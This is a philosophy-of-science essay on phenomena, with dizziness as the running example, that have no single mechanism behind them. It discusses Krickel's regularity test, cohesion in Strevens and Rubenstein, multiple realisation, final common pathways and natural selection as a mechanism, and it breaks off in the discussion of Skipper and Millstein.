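# Phenomena too general for a single mechanistic explanation

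## What a mechanistic explanation is, and what it means to lack a unified one

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a phenomenon by describing the parts of a system, what they do, and how their arrangement enables them to produce the phenomenon. Biologists use mechanistic explanations to show how muscles contract, how cells copy their DNA, and how nerve cells signal to each other. A textbook account of muscle contraction applies to any leg twitch because leg muscles all work in much the same way.

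Some phenomena, like dizziness, have no such common account. Krickel's *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation* lists several mechanisms that lead to dizziness, including a sudden fall in blood pressure, disorders of the inner ear and the action of sedatives on the brain. A physician may be able to explain each patient's dizziness, but no single set of parts and activities explains dizziness in general. Similar cases occur in evolutionary biology, statistics, physics, psychiatry and the study of artificial neural networks. They raise the questions of how to recognize such a phenomenon and what kind of explanation, if any, it still allows.

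### Where this view of explanation came from

For much of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical account of explanation was the covering-law model, which holds that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature and the circumstances. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science retells a well-known difficulty with this model. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height, because the calculation does not depend on which one causes the other.

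Wesley Salmon put causes at the centre of his theory of explanation in 1984, and philosophers with ties to Chicago and Pittsburgh then worked out what causal explanation looks like in the life sciences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces the main steps. In 1993, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists discover mechanisms by decomposing a system and locating its functions in its parts. Stuart Glennan offered what was arguably the first definition of a mechanism in 1996. Many later discussions start from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Machamer, Darden and Craver. They found 597 uses of the word "mechanism" in titles and abstracts of *Nature* and its sister journals between 1992 and 1997, but no adequate analysis of it in philosophy. They confined their analysis to molecular biology and neurobiology, and did not claim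 that every explanation describes a mechanism.

### Transmitter release, step by step

A common example in this literature is the release of neurotransmitter, the chemical one nerve cell uses to signal to the next across a narrow gap (the synaptic cleft).

1. An electrical impulse travels along the first cell and reaches its terminal, where it briefly reverses the voltage across the membrane.
2. The change in voltage opens calcium channels, which are protein pores in the membrane.
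3. Calcium, which is far more concentrated outside the cell than inside, flows in.
4. The calcium causes vesicles, small sacs full of transmitter, to fuse with the membrane. According to *The Core Complex of the Ca2+-Triggered Presynaptic Fusion Machinery*, this takes less than a millisecond.
5. The fused vesicles release their transmitter into the cleft, and it binds to receptors on the second cell.

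Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Most later writers dropped "regular" to include mechanisms that work erratically or only once. The resulting definition, broad enough for most purposes, is that a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that together they bring about a phenomenon. The parts here are the channels, calcium ions, vesicles and membrane, and their activities include opening, flowing in and fusing.

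Organisation is the arrangement of parts and activities in space and time. In the example, the steps have to come in order and the parts have to be in the right places. *Synaptic Vesicle Recycling at the Developing Presynapse* describes scaffolding molecules that hold the calcium channels close to the release machinery, so that calcium briefly becomes extremely concentrated in one tiny region. If the same channels were scattered over the rest of the cell, the calcium they let in would presumably have little effect. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, discusses a related test, which is whether parts can be exchanged for one another. Transmission fails if the ion channels are exchanged for transmitter molecules, whereas a flowing liquid flows the same way when its molecules are exchanged. Philosophers disagree about whether the liquid then counts as a mechanism.

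Each step has its own mechanism. The impulse in step 1, for instance, depends on sodium channels. A spreading change in voltage pushes on positively charged spirals in the channel protein, the spirals turn, a pore opens and sodium enters, which changes the voltage further. Neurobiologists seldom go on to ask about the chemical bonds in the spirals. As Machamer and colleagues observe, researchers in each field stop at a certain level and take the parts at that level as given.

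The same example illustrates two kinds of explanation. An *etiological* explanation gives prior causes, such as the impulse and the calcium entry that made a terminal release transmitter at a particular moment. A *constitutive* explanation describes what a thing's working parts do while it acts, such as how the parts of a synapse turn an electrical signal into a chemical one. Krickel classes the standard account of release as etiological, since the sequence ends in the release and causes it. The distinction matters for unity because cases can share one kind of explanation without sharing the other. Two patients could have the same disturbance of the inner ear, one from an infection and the other from a drug. Their dizziness would then have a common constitutive explanation but no common etiological one.

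### Tokens, types and schemas

A *token mechanism* is a particular instance, such as what happened in one terminal of one animal at one moment. A *mechanism type* is a class of token mechanisms with similar parts, activities and organisation, though how similar they must be is disputed. Neuroscientists usually want to know how release happens in general, so they need a type rather than a single token.

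Descriptions of a type of mechanism usually leave out details. "Voltage change, then calcium entry, then fusion, then release" is a *mechanism schema*, an abstract description that can be filled in with known parts and activities. A fuller description would name synaptotagmin, the protein that senses the calcium, and the SNARE proteins, which sit on the vesicle and the cell membrane and zip together to pull the two membranes into contact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a schema with a *sketch*, whose gaps nobody can yet fill. The account of neurotransmitter release is a bit of both. *The Core Complex of the Ca2+-Triggered Presynaptic Fusion Machinery* lists the proteins but adds that the molecular mechanisms of calcium triggering and fusion are still unclear. This is a reason for caution about any account that looks general, since it may look that way only because details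 are missing, and those details, once found, may differ from case to case.

How abstract a schema is differs from how much it covers. Machamer and colleagues illustrate this with protein synthesis. The schema "DNA to RNA to protein" holds for most protein synthesis in most species, while "RNA to protein" is equally abstract but holds only for some viruses. Even a very abstract description of a single release at a single synapse need not apply to anything else.

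Krickel proposes that a mechanism type *M* explains a phenomenon type *P* if *M* brings about *P* more often than it brings about any other phenomenon, or if more instances of *P* come from *M* than from any other mechanism. Stricter conditions would rule out the accepted explanation of transmitter release. If every token of *M* had to bring about an instance of *P*, the explanation would fail because, as Jim Bogen pointed out in 2005, the release mechanism fails more often than it succeeds. Neuroscientists accept the explanation anyway. Requiring every instance of *P* to come from a token of *M* is also slightly too strict, since a lightning strike or an experimenter can make a terminal release transmitter.

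An explanation is unified to the extent that the same mechanism produces the phenomenon whenever it occurs. A terminal that releases nothing after an impulse is no objection to a unified explanation of release, because there is no release to explain. Releases that come about by some other route do count against it, though only slightly if they are rare accidents. Krickel's comparative test is too weak to establish unity. If disorders of the inner ear accounted for 30 per cent of dizzy spells and no other mechanism accounted for more than 20, the inner ear would pass the test, but 70 per cent of dizzy spells would have some other explanation. Krickel acknowledges a related difficulty, since her definition seems to rule out *multiple realisation*, the production of one kind of phenomenon by different types of mechanism. She responds by letting each mechanism explain the phenomenon in its own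 context, as one mechanism explains vision in insects with compound eyes and another explains it in animals without them.

### How the description sets the task

All of this assumes that we have already chosen *P*. Mechanists hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon, and that relevance to that phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. The *explanandum* is the thing to be explained, under a particular description. The same event can fit many descriptions, some of which cover more events than others.

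All five steps apply to a release that immediately follows an impulse, but not to every "release of transmitter from vesicles". *Molecular Physiology of the Neuronal Synapse* distinguishes three modes: synchronous release, which an impulse triggers; asynchronous release, which comes after a variable delay; and spontaneous release, which happens without any stimulus. The three share their core fusion machinery but require different calcium sensors, so step 1 is not common to all of them and step 4 does not work the same way in each. Instances of the still broader description "fusion of membranes inside living cells" have even less of the mechanism in common. *The release of inhibition model reproduces kinetics and plasticity of neurotransmitter release* reports that similar SNARE proteins fuse virtually all membrane-bound compartments in cells, while the tight link to electrical activity is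 distinctive of the synapse. "One cell signals to another" is broader than "release of transmitter" in a different direction. It includes hormones travelling through the blood, and a vesicle positioned beside its calcium channel is only one of the many arrangements it covers.

If a description *D′* includes every instance of *D* and some others, then any mechanism type that covers all of *D′* also covers all of *D*. Broadening a description can therefore lose a common mechanism but never gain one, as long as the standard for counting mechanisms as the same type stays fixed. Narrowing a description can restore a common mechanism, as when a physician asks about dizziness from an inner ear disorder instead of dizziness in general. Bechtel and Richardson observed that scientists do this routinely, revising their description of a phenomenon as they learn what produces it. Scientists' interests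 influence which description they choose, but once they have chosen, which mechanisms produce the instances is a matter of fact.

The number of instances of a phenomenon is a poor guide to whether they share a mechanism. Membrane fusion happens far more often than dizziness, and in far more kinds of organism, yet it comes much closer to having one mechanism because related proteins carry it out nearly everywhere. The term "dizziness" groups cases by how they feel to the patient, and many different disturbances can produce that feeling.

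### Three claims that are easy to confuse

An explanandum is *heterogeneous* if its instances come about in relevantly different ways. Two other claims sound much like the claim that dizziness is heterogeneous. Let *E* be an explanandum and *x* any one of its instances.

- **Some instance has no mechanism.** There is an *x* in *E* that no mechanism brings about.
- **No single mechanism type covers all instances.** There is no type *T* such that, for every *x* in *E*, a mechanism of type *T* brings about *x*.
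- **No unified explanation of any kind exists.** There is no explanation, mechanistic or otherwise, that holds for every *x* in *E*.

A phenomenon is too general for a single mechanistic explanation when every instance has a mechanism but no single type of mechanism underlies them all. These conditions are compatible, just as every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of every child.

Lacking a unified mechanism is different from having no mechanism at all, which is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fundamental laws and fundamental causal relations as examples of things without mechanisms, since by definition nothing beneath them brings them about. A phenomenon can be chancy or irregular and still have a mechanism. Mechanisms may contain chancy steps, and some mechanists apply the word to sequences that happen only once, as when a historian speaks of the mechanism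 that gave rise to the First World War, an example from the same encyclopedia. Spontaneous release of neurotransmitter has no stimulus, but it still has fusion machinery. Finding another mechanism for dizziness shows researchers how some more cases come about, and is no evidence that any case lacks a mechanism.

Lacking a common type of mechanism would rule out every unified explanation only if all explanations were mechanistic, which is disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions proposed explanations based on a network's abstract layout, on mathematics, or on what a capacity is good for. Hochstein reports a similar argument from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. Neuroscientists find the same computation in different neural circuits, and any number of mechanisms might carry it out. Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists can explain why a circuit performs the computation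 by showing that it is the most efficient way to solve a certain problem, without breaking the circuit down into its parts. David Kaplan and Carl Craver reply that such models still describe mechanisms, though very abstractly, and explain less because of what they leave out.

If Chirimuuta is right, a phenomenon can have a unified explanation without having a common mechanism. Kaplan and Craver's view implies instead that the unified explanation is itself mechanistic, which makes it doubtful that the mechanisms were of different types, at least at that level of abstraction. Their view also faces a difficulty. Michael Silberstein, another critic whom Hochstein discusses, warns that a notion of mechanism loose enough to include everything explains nothing in particular. On a loose enough notion, even dizziness would have a single mechanism, in which something disturbs the sense of balance and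 the patient feels dizzy. Whether a phenomenon with heterogeneous mechanisms has a unified explanation therefore has to be settled case by case, by looking at what the proposed explanation reveals about the instances that their separate mechanisms do not.

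## When two mechanisms count as the same type

Whether dizziness has one mechanism or several depends on when two token mechanisms count as the same type. No two dizzy spells come about in exactly the same way, and any two have something in common, so the standard must require more than some similarity but less than exact similarity. The importance of the choice of standard is easiest to see in Krickel's account of general explanation, because it works by counting cases.

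### Counting cases of dizziness

A mechanism type passes Krickel's test if the phenomenon is its most common result, which she calls *comparative regularity*, or if the mechanism type is the phenomenon's most common source, which she calls *comparative reverse regularity*. She makes both conditions comparative because any fixed threshold, such as half of all cases, would be arbitrary.

Suppose a clinic sees 100 dizzy patients. The table sorts them in three ways, using invented numbers.

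| Sorting | Cases of each type (invented) | Most common source |
|---|---|---|
| Four types | Inner ear 34, fall in blood pressure 30, heart or artery disease 21, drugs 15 | Inner ear |
| Two types merged | Poor blood supply to the brain 51, inner ear 34, drugs 15 | Poor blood supply |
| Inner ear divided | Fall in blood pressure 30, heart or artery disease 21, loose crystals in the inner ear 18, drugs 15, ear infection 10, excess fluid in the inner ear 6 | Fall in blood pressure |

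The same patients and illnesses can give a different most common type, depending on how we group them. With four types, the inner ear accounts for the most cases. But a fall in blood pressure and a blocked artery both make people dizzy by depriving the brain of blood, and Krickel's own list of causes puts them under that one heading. Merging them gives 51 cases, more than the inner ear has. The inner ear also loses first place if we keep the blood supply cases separate and divide the ear disorders by what has gone wrong in the ear.

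The test is useless if mechanisms are sorted too finely or too broadly. If each patient's mechanism is its own type, every type has one case, so they all tie and none explains dizziness. If "something disturbs the sense of balance" describes a single type, that type has all 100 cases.

The test for the most common result has the same weakness, because it depends on how we sort phenomena. Suppose that of 400 falls in blood pressure, 30 cause dizziness, 12 cause fainting, 8 cause blurred vision and 350 cause no symptoms. Dizziness is the most common symptom, so falls in blood pressure seem to explain dizziness even when the inner ear is its most common source. But they fail the test if a symptomless fall counts as a type of phenomenon. Krickel discusses a real example, cancer. Damage to a cell's DNA usually does not lead to cancer, and she counts the cases where it doesn't as a separate phenomenon,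 "occult cancer". The mechanism therefore fails the test for the most common result, and explains cancer only because it is the most common source.

Krickel rejects the view that two mechanisms belong to the same type whenever they bring about the same phenomenon, because it would make multiple realisation impossible by definition. Sameness of type must also depend on parts, activities and organisation. She does not settle whether one additional part makes a new type, or how finely to describe the parts. She expects the answers to depend on what investigators want to explain, what they already know and what their methods allow them to study, and she accepts that whether a mechanism explains a phenomenon will then depend on those things too.

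Her reply that different mechanisms can explain vision in different animals, because the contexts differ, softens the result. Similarly, the body keeps its temperature steady by sweating in some circumstances and shivering in others. She treats the reverse case the same way. The same proteins copy a cell's DNA once in normal conditions and copy it again when regulation fails, so one mechanism explains two phenomena in different contexts. A physician could likewise separate patients who get dizzy when they stand up from those who get dizzy when they roll over in bed. If 22 of 25 patients in the standing group had a fall in blood pressure, few people would object to calling that fall the explanation for the group's dizziness.

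The reply works only if we can identify the contexts without first knowing the mechanisms. If the context is "patients with a disordered inner ear", the inner ear is bound to be what explains their dizziness, and we could pick a context for any other mechanism in the same way. Even well-chosen contexts give us only local explanations, and dizziness in general still has no explanation.

### Where convention comes in

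In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that human convention always plays some part in deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type. He is criticizing the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds, which are categories that reflect real divisions in nature. According to the theory, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. This seems to settle disputes over whether to lump things into one kind or split them into several, since two things would belong to one kind if the same mechanism sustained their shared properties. Craver objects that we would then have to decide when two mechanisms are the same, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Conventions enter into those decisions "partly but ineliminably", so he doubts that the theory can settle the disputes objectively.

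Whether two mechanisms count as the same type is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of convention. Blocked arteries and falls in blood pressure both reduce blood flow to the brain, but only one of them involves a blockage. Those are facts, but deciding which matters more is a matter of convention. A physician choosing a treatment has reason to separate the cases, because extra fluids may help a patient with low blood pressure but will not open an artery. A physiologist who wants to know what brain cells do when they run short of oxygen has reason to group them. The classification also depends on where a mechanism is taken to end. The mechanism of ear-related dizziness has little in common with that of a fall in blood pressure if it ends at the nerve that leaves the ear, but the two may share their last steps if it includes whatever the brain does when someone feels dizzy.

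Benjamin Sheredos, as Krickel reports, questions whether mechanisms themselves give us any reason to seek general explanations. Some mechanists hold that an explanation is the mechanism itself, a part of the world that exists whether or not anyone describes it. This view is easy to accept for token mechanisms, which have a place and a time. A general explanation would seem to need something more, such as a universal, a single feature that many separate things literally share. Sheredos argues that mechanists, as naturalists, cannot accept universals that exist outside space and time. Saying that a universal exists in each of its instances doesn't help, because identifying those instances already requires the generalisation that the universal was supposed to make true. He concludes that the preference for general explanations comes from norms about knowledge and understanding, which mechanisms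 alone cannot supply.

Krickel accepts that such norms may shape how we describe types, but holds that once we choose a description, the tokens it covers make it true or false. Even so, if Sheredos is right, the patients' mechanisms give researchers no reason to expect one general explanation of dizziness.

Mechanists try to limit how freely one may describe a mechanism, for instance by saying that a good explanation divides a system at its natural joints. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that they have not explained what this requires. She imagines dividing a nerve cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next until the last one releases transmitter. This model describes real parts and causes but explains almost nothing. It would also fit a row of four dominoes, so it is a poor basis for saying that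 two systems share a mechanism. Franklin-Hall notes that a model has to be somewhat abstract to apply to every system behind a regularity. A useful standard for sameness of type would have to specify when a model is too abstract.

### Cohesion

Michael Strevens proposed such a standard in his book *Depth* (2008). As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains in its review of the book, he starts with a detailed and true causal model of an event, from which it follows that the event occurs. He then removes details to arrive at the abstract version that best combines three qualities:

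- *Generality* is the breadth of the range of possible systems that the model fits.
- *Accuracy* is how closely what follows from the model matches the thing to be explained.
- *Cohesion* is the requirement that the model describe one kind of causal process.

If Suzy breaks a window with a red rock, the procedure removes the rock's colour, because the window would have broken whatever colour the rock was. It keeps the fact that the rock was heavy enough to break the window.

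If generality were the only criterion, the procedure would go too far. "Suzy threw a heavy rock or set off a bomb" fits more possible situations than "Suzy threw a heavy rock", and the window breaks in all of them. Adding more alternatives would make the model even more general without making it less accurate. To prevent this, Strevens also requires a model to be cohesive. A model is cohesive if all the particular ways it could be true form one connected region when arranged so that similar causal processes lie close together. As a partial test, he suggests tracing how each system changes over time as a thread through the space of its possible states. The threads of a cohesive model form one continuous bundle, but those of the rock-or-bomb model form two, so it fails the test.

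The test gives a reason to group some of the dizzy patients together. In a simplified picture, blood flow to the brain equals pressure divided by the resistance of the vessels. Halving the pressure halves the flow, and so does doubling the resistance, or reducing the pressure to three quarters while raising the resistance by half. A series of mixed cases, all with the same reduced flow, therefore connects a pure fall in blood pressure to a pure narrowing of the arteries. The model "too little blood reaches the brain" covers a connected region, and the 51 cases belong together.

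These cases are harder to connect to inner-ear cases, because no series of small changes turns a blood-flow problem into a loose crystal in the ear. But a patient might have mild forms of both problems that cause dizziness only in combination. Such mixed cases would form a thin strip joining the two regions, and a simple test of connectedness would count the regions as one.

A measure of how cohesive a model is would help here, but the reviewers complain that Strevens provides none. In their reading, a model is either cohesive or not. He also doesn't say exactly how to weigh cohesion against generality and accuracy, so it is unclear how much generality would make up for joining two loosely related processes. His account is clearer about cases that are plainly separate. He holds that the mechanism that explains a causal generalisation also explains each instance of it. If a loose crystal explains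 one dizzy spell and a blocked artery explains another, no single explanation of this kind can cover both.

Any such test needs a standard of similarity. Strevens suggests that fundamental physics may provide one. Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, accepts that explanation needs something like cohesion but calls the appeal to fundamental physics "hopelessly optimistic". He proposes that we count processes as similar when doing so helps us organise causal knowledge. The best classification in a field is then the one that lets researchers state informative, unified causal generalisations with many instances.

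Hall illustrates the value of organisation with a sequence of numbers that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. It looks patternless until one writes it in rows of four and sees that the columns contain the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers and the primes. The new layout lets the reader understand the sequence without changing any of the numbers. By this standard, "poor blood supply to the brain" is a good type if physiologists can say a lot that holds for all 51 patients, and "dizziness from any cause" is a poor one if they can say little about how it comes about. Hall admits that nobody yet has a proper theory of what makes a way of organising causal knowledge effective.

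Hall also thinks that sameness of type may matter to the explanation of a single event. In his example, one nerve cell makes a target cell fire while blocking a backup cell that would otherwise have done so. The signal that would have set off the backup affects the colour in which the target fires, but does not explain why it fires. Hall argues that Strevens's procedure cannot exclude that signal from the explanation. He suggests that the active cell explains the firing because its path to the target closely resembles many other cases of nerve cells making each other fire. If he is right, we cannot explain each dizzy spell before asking which explanations are alike, because we already use judgements of likeness to help decide what explains each spell.

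Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, bases cohesion on similarities between the properties that a science studies. The paper starts with a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at anything red and pecks when shown a scarlet tile. "The tile was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, since she would also have pecked at crimson, and "the tile was coloured" is too general. But Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin. "The tile was red or someone tickled her chin" is more general than "the tile was red" and also guarantees a peck, so if we always preferred the most general sufficient cause, we would have to prefer this odd combination.

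Rubenstein avoids this by placing properties in spaces according to their similarity. Red occupies one connected region in the space of colours, while red-or-green occupies two, with other colours between them. Red-or-tickled does not fit in any one space, because colours and tickles do not vary along a common scale. A cause is cohesive if it occupies a connected region of one space, or if it combines several such causes with "and". For spaces made of separate points, such as a five-step political scale from far left to far right, Rubenstein requires a region to have no gaps. "Far left or centre left" is therefore cohesive, but "far left or centre" is not, because it skips centre left.

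Neuroscientists as well as philosophers use these spaces. When neuroscientists plot how strongly a nerve cell responds to different colours, they need to know which colours are close to which in order to tell a simple curve through their data from a complicated one. Rubenstein suggests that the similarity of properties may depend on the laws they take part in, so red would be close to orange because both affect light and eyes in similar ways. Rubenstein does not expect a single correct measure of cohesion and accepts that some cases will have no definite answer. A graded measure, unlike a yes-or-no test, could give a low score to two large regions joined by a thin strip.

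For dizziness, Rubenstein's account agrees with Strevens's test. Every level of blood flow below some threshold lies in one connected stretch, while "low blood flow or a loose crystal" does not fit in any one space. The two can disagree, because Rubenstein looks for connected regions among causes, whereas Strevens looks at the whole process from cause to effect. In an example from Hall, one projectile breaks a window by hitting it, and another, launched slightly differently, misses but breaks the window with a sonic boom. The launches are close together, but the processes are very different. A standard for mechanisms has to take account of that difference, since a mechanism includes the steps between cause and effect. Rubenstein thinks the general approach is compatible with applying cohesion to whole processes.

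### Multiple realisation: Fodor, Kim and Sober

Philosophers began arguing about lists of alternatives well before Strevens, in a dispute over whether psychology and economics reduce to physics. Endicott (2005), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes this multiplicity as variability in the mechanism and materials from which a type of thing can be made. A wooden mousetrap and a steel one of the same design differ only in materials, while a spring trap and a glue trap catch mice by different mechanisms. The usual example in philosophy is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* says pain might be a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in computers and a state of green slime in extraterrestrials.

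In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor argued that multiple realisation prevents the laws of the special sciences (those other than basic physics) from reducing to physical laws. Economists can state laws about money, but coins, cheques and strings of shells have no interesting physical description in common. Money is physically varied in the same way as dizziness, so a physical version of an economic law would have to begin "if something is a coin of this sort, or a cheque of that sort, or ...", and Fodor denied that such a statement is a law. He accepted that each particular payment is a physical event, but denied that money in general matches any one physical type.

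Fodor took this to support the independence of the special sciences. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). He uses the example of jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If many samples of jade are green but all of them prove to be jadeite, they give us little reason to expect nephrite to be green. Scientific kinds are supposed to allow *projection*, the step from observed instances to new ones, and jade does not reliably allow it. If pain has equally varied physical bases, what we learn from one sort of creature may not hold for another. Kim concludes that such kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a phrase McClamrock quotes in *Emergence Unscathed* in order to dispute it.

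Dizziness fails Kim's test in some respects and may pass it in others. A trial of balance exercises on patients with inner ear disorders provides little evidence about patients with blocked arteries. But dizzy people may be more likely to fall whatever has made them dizzy, because the risk comes from being unsteady. If so, a nurse can use falls in one group to predict falls in the other. Similarly, both minerals called jade are tough enough for fine carving, so a carver can generalise about jade even though a chemist cannot. Kim's argument therefore counts against using a heterogeneous kind for some predictions, but does not justify giving up the kind altogether.

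Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, works out how projection fails when laws are probabilistic. If *P* comes about in two ways, *A*₁ and *A*₂, then the probability of a result *Q* given *P* is a weighted average:

Pr(*Q* | *P*) = Pr(*Q* | *A*₁) × Pr(*A*₁ | *P*) + Pr(*Q* | *A*₂) × Pr(*A*₂ | *P*)

Suppose balance exercises help 70 per cent of patients with inner ear disorders and nobody else. In the invented clinic, where 34 per cent of dizzy patients have such disorders, the exercises help about 24 per cent of all dizzy patients. In a heart clinic where the share is 10 per cent, they help 7 per cent. The exercises work in the same way in both clinics, but the proportion of dizzy patients they help changes with the mix of patients. A stable rate across different populations would be some evidence of a common mechanism, though different mechanisms can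 also happen to produce the same rate.

Sober's main targets are Fodor and the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam asked why a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The geometrical answer is that the peg's face measures about 1.3 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole. Putnam argued that a list of the positions of all the peg's atoms would be no explanation, or a terrible one, because it would not apply to any other peg. Sober replies that the atomic account gives more detail than most people want but is still an explanation. He finds no objective rule for choosing between the breadth of the geometrical account and the depth of the atomic one, and he thinks science has room for both.

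Sober also does not share Fodor's objection to laws that contain "or". The law that water boils above 100 °C at a certain pressure is in effect a long list, since it covers water at 101 °C, at 102 °C and so on. Sober grants that water boils by the same physical process at all these temperatures, while the different physical forms of money have no such process in common, but he does not see why this difference should prevent a list from being a law. He thinks that if someone derives an economic law from a complete list of physical cases, it is no longer a mystery why the law holds.

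Strevens and Rubenstein later tried to capture the contrast Sober grants with cohesion. The contrast may not affect whether a statement is a law, but it does affect whether the statement's instances share a mechanism. Sober mocks the idea that pineapples and prime numbers have something in common because each is a pineapple or a prime number. He treats this as a problem about describing what cases have in common, which he separates from explaining them. But judging whether cases share a mechanism requires a description of what they have in common, and a list doesn't provide one.

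### Ross and the scope of causal control

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, argues that the choice between breadth and depth is less a matter of taste than Sober supposes. Sober considers why one smoker got cancer, and naming the particular carcinogen in the smoke can help explain that case. But multiple realisation shows up only across many cases. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, removing one of them prevents only some of the cancers, whereas getting people to stop smoking prevents the cancers that any of them would have caused. Ross calls this the *scope* of a cause's control. She argues that smoking is objectively the better explanation of lung cancer across a population, because the single carcinogen explains too little.

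Her argument concerns causes, and a cause with wide scope need not work through a common mechanism. Smoking could lead to cancer through several carcinogens that damage cells in different ways, and a health campaign would still be right to target smoking. Prevention requires a shared cause that people can change, but not a shared mechanism linking that cause to the disease.

Judged by scope alone, lists would also do well, because a list of all the carcinogens covers every case that "smoking" covers. Ross gives four reasons to reject lists. First, scientists rarely explain a disease by listing its causes, and such lists would be very long. Between 75 and 300 gene mutations, for example, can cause retinitis pigmentosa, a disease of the retina. Second, it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on a list as if it were a single cause. Third, a list does not unify the cases in the way researchers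 hope to when they look for a shared cause. Fourth, a list does not explain why so many causes have the same effect.

The first of these reasons is the weakest, since it may only reflect a wish for brevity. The last is harder to rebut, because someone could know all the mutations and how each one acts without seeing why they lead to the same disease. Physicists face the same question about *universality*, where systems with different small-scale details behave alike on a large scale.

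For many diseases, Ross finds the answer in a *final common pathway*, a late stage through which all or most of the separate causes act. In retinitis pigmentosa this stage is the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, and in Parkinson's disease, of nerve cells that release dopamine. The shared stage can be a molecule, a type of cell or a brain circuit, so researchers cannot know in advance how detailed a unified explanation will be. When a disease has such a pathway, we can say exactly which part of the explanation is unified. Patients with retinitis pigmentosa, for example, have different mechanisms up to the death of the cells and a common one from there to the loss of sight.

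A shared last stage is informative only if we can describe it independently of its result. The death of retinal cells meets this requirement because a pathologist can see it under a microscope without knowing whether the patient was blind. One might propose that every case of dizziness passes through a stage in which the brain receives conflicting information about the body's position. If neuroscientists found such a stage and could describe the cells involved, the different forms of dizziness would share a mechanism at the end. But if they could say only that "something in the brain produces the sensation", they would have a role-only description, one that identifies a part solely by what it does. It would apply to every dizzy patient because it adds little to the fact that the patient is dizzy. The philosopher Joyce Havstad objects to this sort of description in accounts of natural selection.

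## Gene expression, respiration and natural selection

A role-only description is easiest to recognise beside a fuller one. Havstad (2011), in *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism*, begins with gene expression, the process by which a cell uses a gene to make a protein. The cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA (transcription), then reads the RNA and links amino acids into a protein (translation). The particular DNA, RNA and protein differ from gene to gene, but a chemist could recognise each of them in a test tube, because DNA and RNA are always chains of nucleotides and proteins are always chains of amino acids. Transcription and translation also happen in very similar ways each time, and biologists can describe them without mentioning what they contribute to gene expression.

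Havstad's comparison suggests testing any proposed general mechanism by asking whether investigators can identify its parts and activities apart from their roles in it. Gene expression passes this test, although Havstad calls its mechanism only "relatively uniform". For example, some genes have RNA as their final product, so their expression doesn't involve translation.

Respiration is even harder to explain with a single mechanism. Mammals breathe with lungs, fish with gills, and insects through spiracles, which are openings in the body wall that lead to a network of air tubes. Havstad notes that nobody offers a general mechanism of respiration, and wonders what its parts would be: "The respirator, the respiratee, and the act of respiring?" These terms apply to every animal that breathes because they leave out how it breathes.

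Breathing animals all take up oxygen by diffusion. In lungs, in gills and at the ends of an insect's air tubes, oxygen crosses a thin, moist layer from where it is plentiful to where it is scarce. It crosses faster if the surface is larger, the layer is thinner or the difference in concentration is greater, and a physiologist can measure all of these without knowing what the tissue is for. Animals differ in how they bring oxygen to the surface and what happens to it afterwards. A mammal's diaphragm draws in air and its blood carries the oxygen away, whereas an insect's tubes deliver air almost directly to its tissues. Animals therefore come close to sharing a mechanism for taking up oxygen, but not for breathing as a whole.

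### What natural selection requires

Biologists usually describe natural selection by three conditions: the organisms in a population differ in their traits, these differences cause some to have more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the traits. Richard Lewontin set out these conditions in 1970, and Pérez-González and Luque start from them in *Evolutionary Causes as Mechanisms*.

The standard example in the dispute is a population of seashore snails, some with high-spired shells and some with low-spired. Crabs prey more successfully on the high-spired snails, so low-spired ones gradually replace them. Suppose that half the snails start out low-spired, and that 80 per cent of these survive to breed, compared with 40 per cent of the high-spired snails (these numbers are invented). Low-spired survivors then outnumber high-spired ones by two to one. If the young inherit their parents'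 shape, the low-spired share rises from 50 per cent to 67, 80 and then 89 over three generations, but if they don't, every generation starts again at 50 per cent.

Population geneticists have a formula for the change in one generation:

Δ*p* = *p* × (*w** − *w̄*) / *w̄*

Here *p* is the frequency of a variant, *w** is its carriers' average chance of surviving to breed and *w̄* is the average chance for the whole population. For the first generation of snails, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.6, or about 0.17. It contains nothing about crabs or shells, and would give the same answer for moths with the same survival rates.

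### Skipper and Millstein's three problems

Skipper and Millstein (2004), in *Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms*, asked whether natural selection fits the two leading definitions of a mechanism, one by Glennan and one by Machamer and colleagues. According to Levy, in *Three Kinds of New Mechanism*, they drew natural selection as an annotated flow chart and compared it with each definition. They found problems with organisation, productive continuity and regularity.

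A mechanism's parts must be organised in some way, but it is unclear what the parts of natural selection are. Some philosophers say they are organisms and others say populations. The parts also do not seem to need a particular layout. A synapse works only if its vesicles are close to its calcium channels, whereas crabs can change a snail population from almost anywhere on the shore.

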